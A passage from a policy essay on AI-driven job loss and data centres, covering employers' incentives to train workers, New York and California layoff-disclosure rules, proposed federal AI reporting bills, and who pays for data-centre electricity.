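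Governments could learn much more from the new programmes if they chose participants by lottery whenever applicants outnumber places. Starting early would help, because good trials take years. WorkAdvance enrolled its first participants in June 2011 and published its two-year results in 2016. At that speed, a trial for displaced office workers that began in January 2027 would report around the end of 2031. States could shorten the wait by using employers' quarterly wage reports and publishing results as they arrive.

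## What businesses will do unprompted and what they would have to be required to do

Employers decide whom to train and whom to dismiss long before a public programme reaches anyone, and a new data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills before it starts operating. AI developers mostly kept the safety promises that suited their business. Other firms will probably behave the same way, so it helps to ask who gains from each action.

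| Action | What the firm gains | What it will probably do unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Train staff to use its own AI tools | More output from the people it keeps | Quite a lot |
| Teach skills that other employers want too | Little, if the worker leaves | Less than the country needs |
| Admit that AI caused layoffs | Credit with investors, trouble with staff and the public | Tell investors |
| Pay its own electricity bill | Power | All of it |
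| Cover the rise in other people's bills | Permission to build | Promise it while the permission is in doubt |

### Why employers train too little

An employer will readily pay to teach staff a system that only it uses, because no rival wants that skill. It has less reason to pay for general skills. As the economist Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964), if other firms value a skill, they will bid for the people who have it, and the employer that paid for the course must raise their wages or lose them.

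Suppose a course costs $3,000, including wages for the hours in class, and raises a worker's output by $2,000 a year for three years, after which the skill is out of date. The country gains $6,000 in output, or $3,000 after the cost of the course, since workers who quit take the skill with them. But the employer has to pass half the added output on in wages, which leaves it $1,000 a year, and one trained worker in five leaves each year. The employer can expect $1,000, then $800, then $640, a total of $2,440, so it would lose $560 on the course.

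Many workers cannot afford to pay for training by accepting lower wages while they learn, and a clerk has no good way of knowing which AI skills will still matter in three years.

Employers pay for some general training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in the 1990s that employers can afford to because rivals cannot easily see what a worker has learned and so don't offer higher wages for it. An AI certificate shows rivals what the worker has learned, which makes a course more valuable to the worker but less attractive to the employer paying for it.

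Surveys suggest that AI training was uncommon when employers began buying the tools. In an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American workers, about half had taken a class or had extra training in the previous year, and 12 percent of all workers had training that covered using AI. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG of workers in 11 countries, only about a third thought their AI training was adequate. Both surveys predate this year's models, and the share of workers with AI training has probably risen since.

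AI companies have announced their own education programmes. OpenAI promised in September 2025 to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Microsoft had already promised $4 billion in cash and technology over five years for AI education. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also put $23 million into an academy, run with a teachers' union, that aims to train 400,000 teachers, or less than $60 per teacher.

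Companies that sell AI have a better reason than most to pay for general skills, because people who learn to use AI become customers. But they gain little from retraining a laid-off bookkeeper as a nurse, as does the firm that laid her off. Yet in the evidence on retraining, workers exposed to AI gained most of their extra earnings by moving into less exposed occupations.

A subsidy could close the gap. In the example above, a $600 grant would turn the employer's loss into a small profit. Amodei supports such grants. But a government cannot easily tell which courses would have gone ahead anyway. If four in five would have gone ahead without the grant, the government spends $3,000 for each additional course, which is the full price of the course. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* covers six bills introduced in the year to mid-March 2026 and raises doubts about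 whether pilots, grants and employer tax credits could expand fast enough if AI's effects came quickly.

France makes most employers pay up to 1 percent of their payroll into training funds, so firms that poach trained staff also help pay for training. But a levy can fund courses that nobody needs, and in the United States, Congress or a state legislature would have to impose it.

### New York's question about automation

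Employers get some return from training workers but almost none from telling the state that they have replaced people with machines. New York has unintentionally tested this.

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state to give notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 the state's labour department began asking employers to tick a box on the notice form if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then to name the technology (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

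More than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026).

The answers might be true. If automation contributed to one notice in 100, and the notices were independent, there would be a 20 percent chance of finding no cases among 160. At one in 50, the chance would be only 4 percent. So the result is good evidence against widespread automation layoffs only if employers answered honestly, and they had several reasons not to say yes.

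The question was weak. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the legislature never wrote it into the act, so employers may be unsure whether they have to answer. The form also doesn't define "technological innovation or automation", and employers may not know whether AI has to be the sole cause or only one of several. In Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

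Answering yes could also hurt the company. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a firm that sells software for managing layoffs, spoke of "real reputational risk" in blaming AI (Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025)). It might also have cost money, because Governor Kathy Hochul's original proposal would have required employers that blamed AI to give the dismissed workers access to training and support (SHRM's *Proposed AI Disclosure Under New York's WARN Act*).

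Companies are much more forthcoming with investors. The software company Oracle said in its June 2026 annual securities filing that adopting AI "has resulted" in workforce reductions. Its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. The payments company Block cut its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI in a letter to shareholders. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports both cases. Neither case proves that anyone gave New York a false answer. But investors may reward a company for replacing staff with software, and the law punishes companies that mislead investors about facts important to those investors, whereas companies gained no reward for answering the New York form candidly.

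National counts differ just as widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 by the end of November, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. The 2026 cuts attributed to AI made up 21 percent of all those the firm recorded. In a Gallup poll published in June, 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason they lost their jobs.

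### What a stricter duty would ask

California has corrected some of New York's mistakes. SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, puts the duty in the statute and applies it to layoffs that AI or other automation caused "in whole or in substantial part". The notice must give the number of jobs lost for that reason, the occupations, the functions the employer will automate and the kind of technology. It must also carry the heading "This notice is for a technology displacement." The state will publish a quarterly summary. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, while Giella gives July 2027. Since October, Connecticut has required employers to address AI in their layoff notices.

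Neither law covers an employer that just stops hiring, which is where the evidence of harm to young workers is strongest. New York's legislature tried to cover this in June by passing the AI Labor Information Act, 38 to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly (The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). Each year, businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded businesses would have to estimate how many people they had displaced or hired, how many workers' hours had changed, and how many posts they had left unfilled because of AI. A late report could cost $500 a day, though Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* notes that businesses would have 90 days to put things right. Supporters were still urging Hochul to sign the bill in late August, and she has until the end of the year to decide.

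Warner and Hawley introduced a similar federal reporting bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, on 5 November 2025. It would require companies and federal agencies to report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The reports would cover layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining that resulted from AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*.

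The bill would cover publicly traded companies first. The government would then have 180 days to write rules that also cover some private companies, taking account of their size, revenue and industry (Workplace Privacy Report's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025)). That order makes sense because listed companies already report every quarter, but it would initially leave out the large law and accounting partnerships, which employ many of the junior office workers affected.

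The Senate sent the bill to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where it has stalled. Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, introduced a House version on 18 June 2026. Like every unfinished bill, both will lapse on 3 January.

### Empty answers and penalties on automation

Critics of these bills doubt that even willing employers could answer accurately. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them outright. Suppose ten people use AI to do the work of twelve, and the firm later loses a client and dismisses three. Nobody at the firm can say how many of those three people lost their jobs because of AI. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned that totals built from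 such guesses "may lead lawmakers to draw faulty conclusions". He would rather the state work with AI companies to get prompt data on how people use their models.

Their objection is a good argument against asking employers to identify causes. It has less force against asking for things they can count, such as how many people they employ in each occupation, how many vacancies they advertised and which tasks their AI systems now do. Statisticians could then compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that did not, and no employer would have to admit to cutting jobs because of AI. The New York and federal bills ask for both kinds of information. Their sponsors could improve them by dropping "due to AI" from most of the questions, though the bills might lose some supporters if they no longer asked employers whether AI was responsible.

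An earlier version of New York's reporting bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, removed the tax because she could not say clearly enough where the money would go. Oliver Roberts of Washington University's law school, who worked on the revision, said companies should not suffer for adopting technology that makes them more productive. A separate New York bill would go further than the tax by giving workers displaced by automation 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place in a retraining programme, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations.

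New York State's LOADinG Act forbids almost every public employer to use automated systems in ways that displace staff. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects in *New York's LOADinG Act* that an agency may not give a system any duty its employees now perform, even if nobody loses a job or any wages. It expects slower adoption and a costlier government. This prediction is based on the law's wording rather than on measured effects, but it is plausible because a benefits office with a six-month backlog, for example, could not let software take over the routine claims.

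Penalties also make reporting less honest, because an employer that owes money whenever it attributes job losses to AI has a strong reason to report a different cause. A government that wants both honest reporting and compensation for workers should therefore fund the compensation from general taxes or a broad levy, and none of it should depend on the cause the employer reports.

### Who pays for a data centre's electricity

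Data centres have become an election issue, and companies that need land, water and local permits have noticed. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll in November said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

Microsoft promised in January 2026 to ask utilities for rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover the electricity price increases the data centres cause. In March, several of the largest technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to build or buy the new generating capacity they need and pay for the grid connections.

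These promises differ. Suppose a region uses 100 units of electricity at $50 each, and a data centre adds 5 units of demand, which raises the price to $55. The data centre's own bill is $275. Everyone else pays $5 more on each of the original 100 units, or $500 in total. A company that pays its own way covers only the $275, while one that absorbs the increase, as Amodei thinks AI companies should, also covers the $500. A company that brings enough new generation with it may prevent the price rise altogether.

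The first sum can be read from a meter, but the second has to be estimated because it depends on what the price would have been without the data centre. Fuel costs, weather and other new customers also affect the price. Anthropic said it would work with utilities and outside experts on those estimates. To check the result, the public would need to see the method and the payments as well as the promise, but contracts between utilities and large customers are often confidential, as Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard described in 2025.

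Several states now require large data centres to cover part of the cost of supplying them with power, instead of relying on promises. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ordered new large data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they say they will need, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays for 85, so other customers no longer risk paying for most of a line built for a data centre that never opens. Virginia's regulator approved similar minimum payments that November. Both regulators used powers they already had. In Oregon, the legislature passed a law in 2025 that requires regulators to put the largest electricity users in a separate customer class, so that households don't pay those users' costs through their rates.

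New York Governor Hochul ordered a moratorium of up to one year on large data centres, after saying in May that she was not considering a full one (WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026)). The legislature passed a stricter version, which technology firms strongly oppose, and Hochul must decide on it by the end of the year, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

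VandeHei would replace this patchwork with his national standard, which covers water and environmental damage as well as electricity. It would also share the gains with residents, perhaps as dividends or cash. He expects companies to accept it because the public backlash has frightened them. He may be right that they are frightened, but companies make their best offers before they have their permits. Once the building is running, the town has much less to bargain with, so residents should want the terms in a contract or a tariff before construction starts. Congress would also have to pass a single national standard, since states control most retail electricity prices.

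Amodei suspects that anger about data centres is mostly an outlet for wider economic fears about AI. If he is right, paying everything they owe may not make companies any more welcome.

Firms do the most voluntarily when they receive the benefit themselves, and they will do somewhat more when they need someone's permission. Beyond that, the right policy depends on what officials can observe. A regulator can read a meter and send a bill, so a legal duty works well for electricity. Officials can't observe an employer's reasons for a dismissal, so requiring employers to report jobs and vacancies will produce better information than requiring them to explain dismissals. An employer can satisfy a training requirement with an hour of video, so it is wiser to pay for courses that workers choose and finish than to require employers to provide them.
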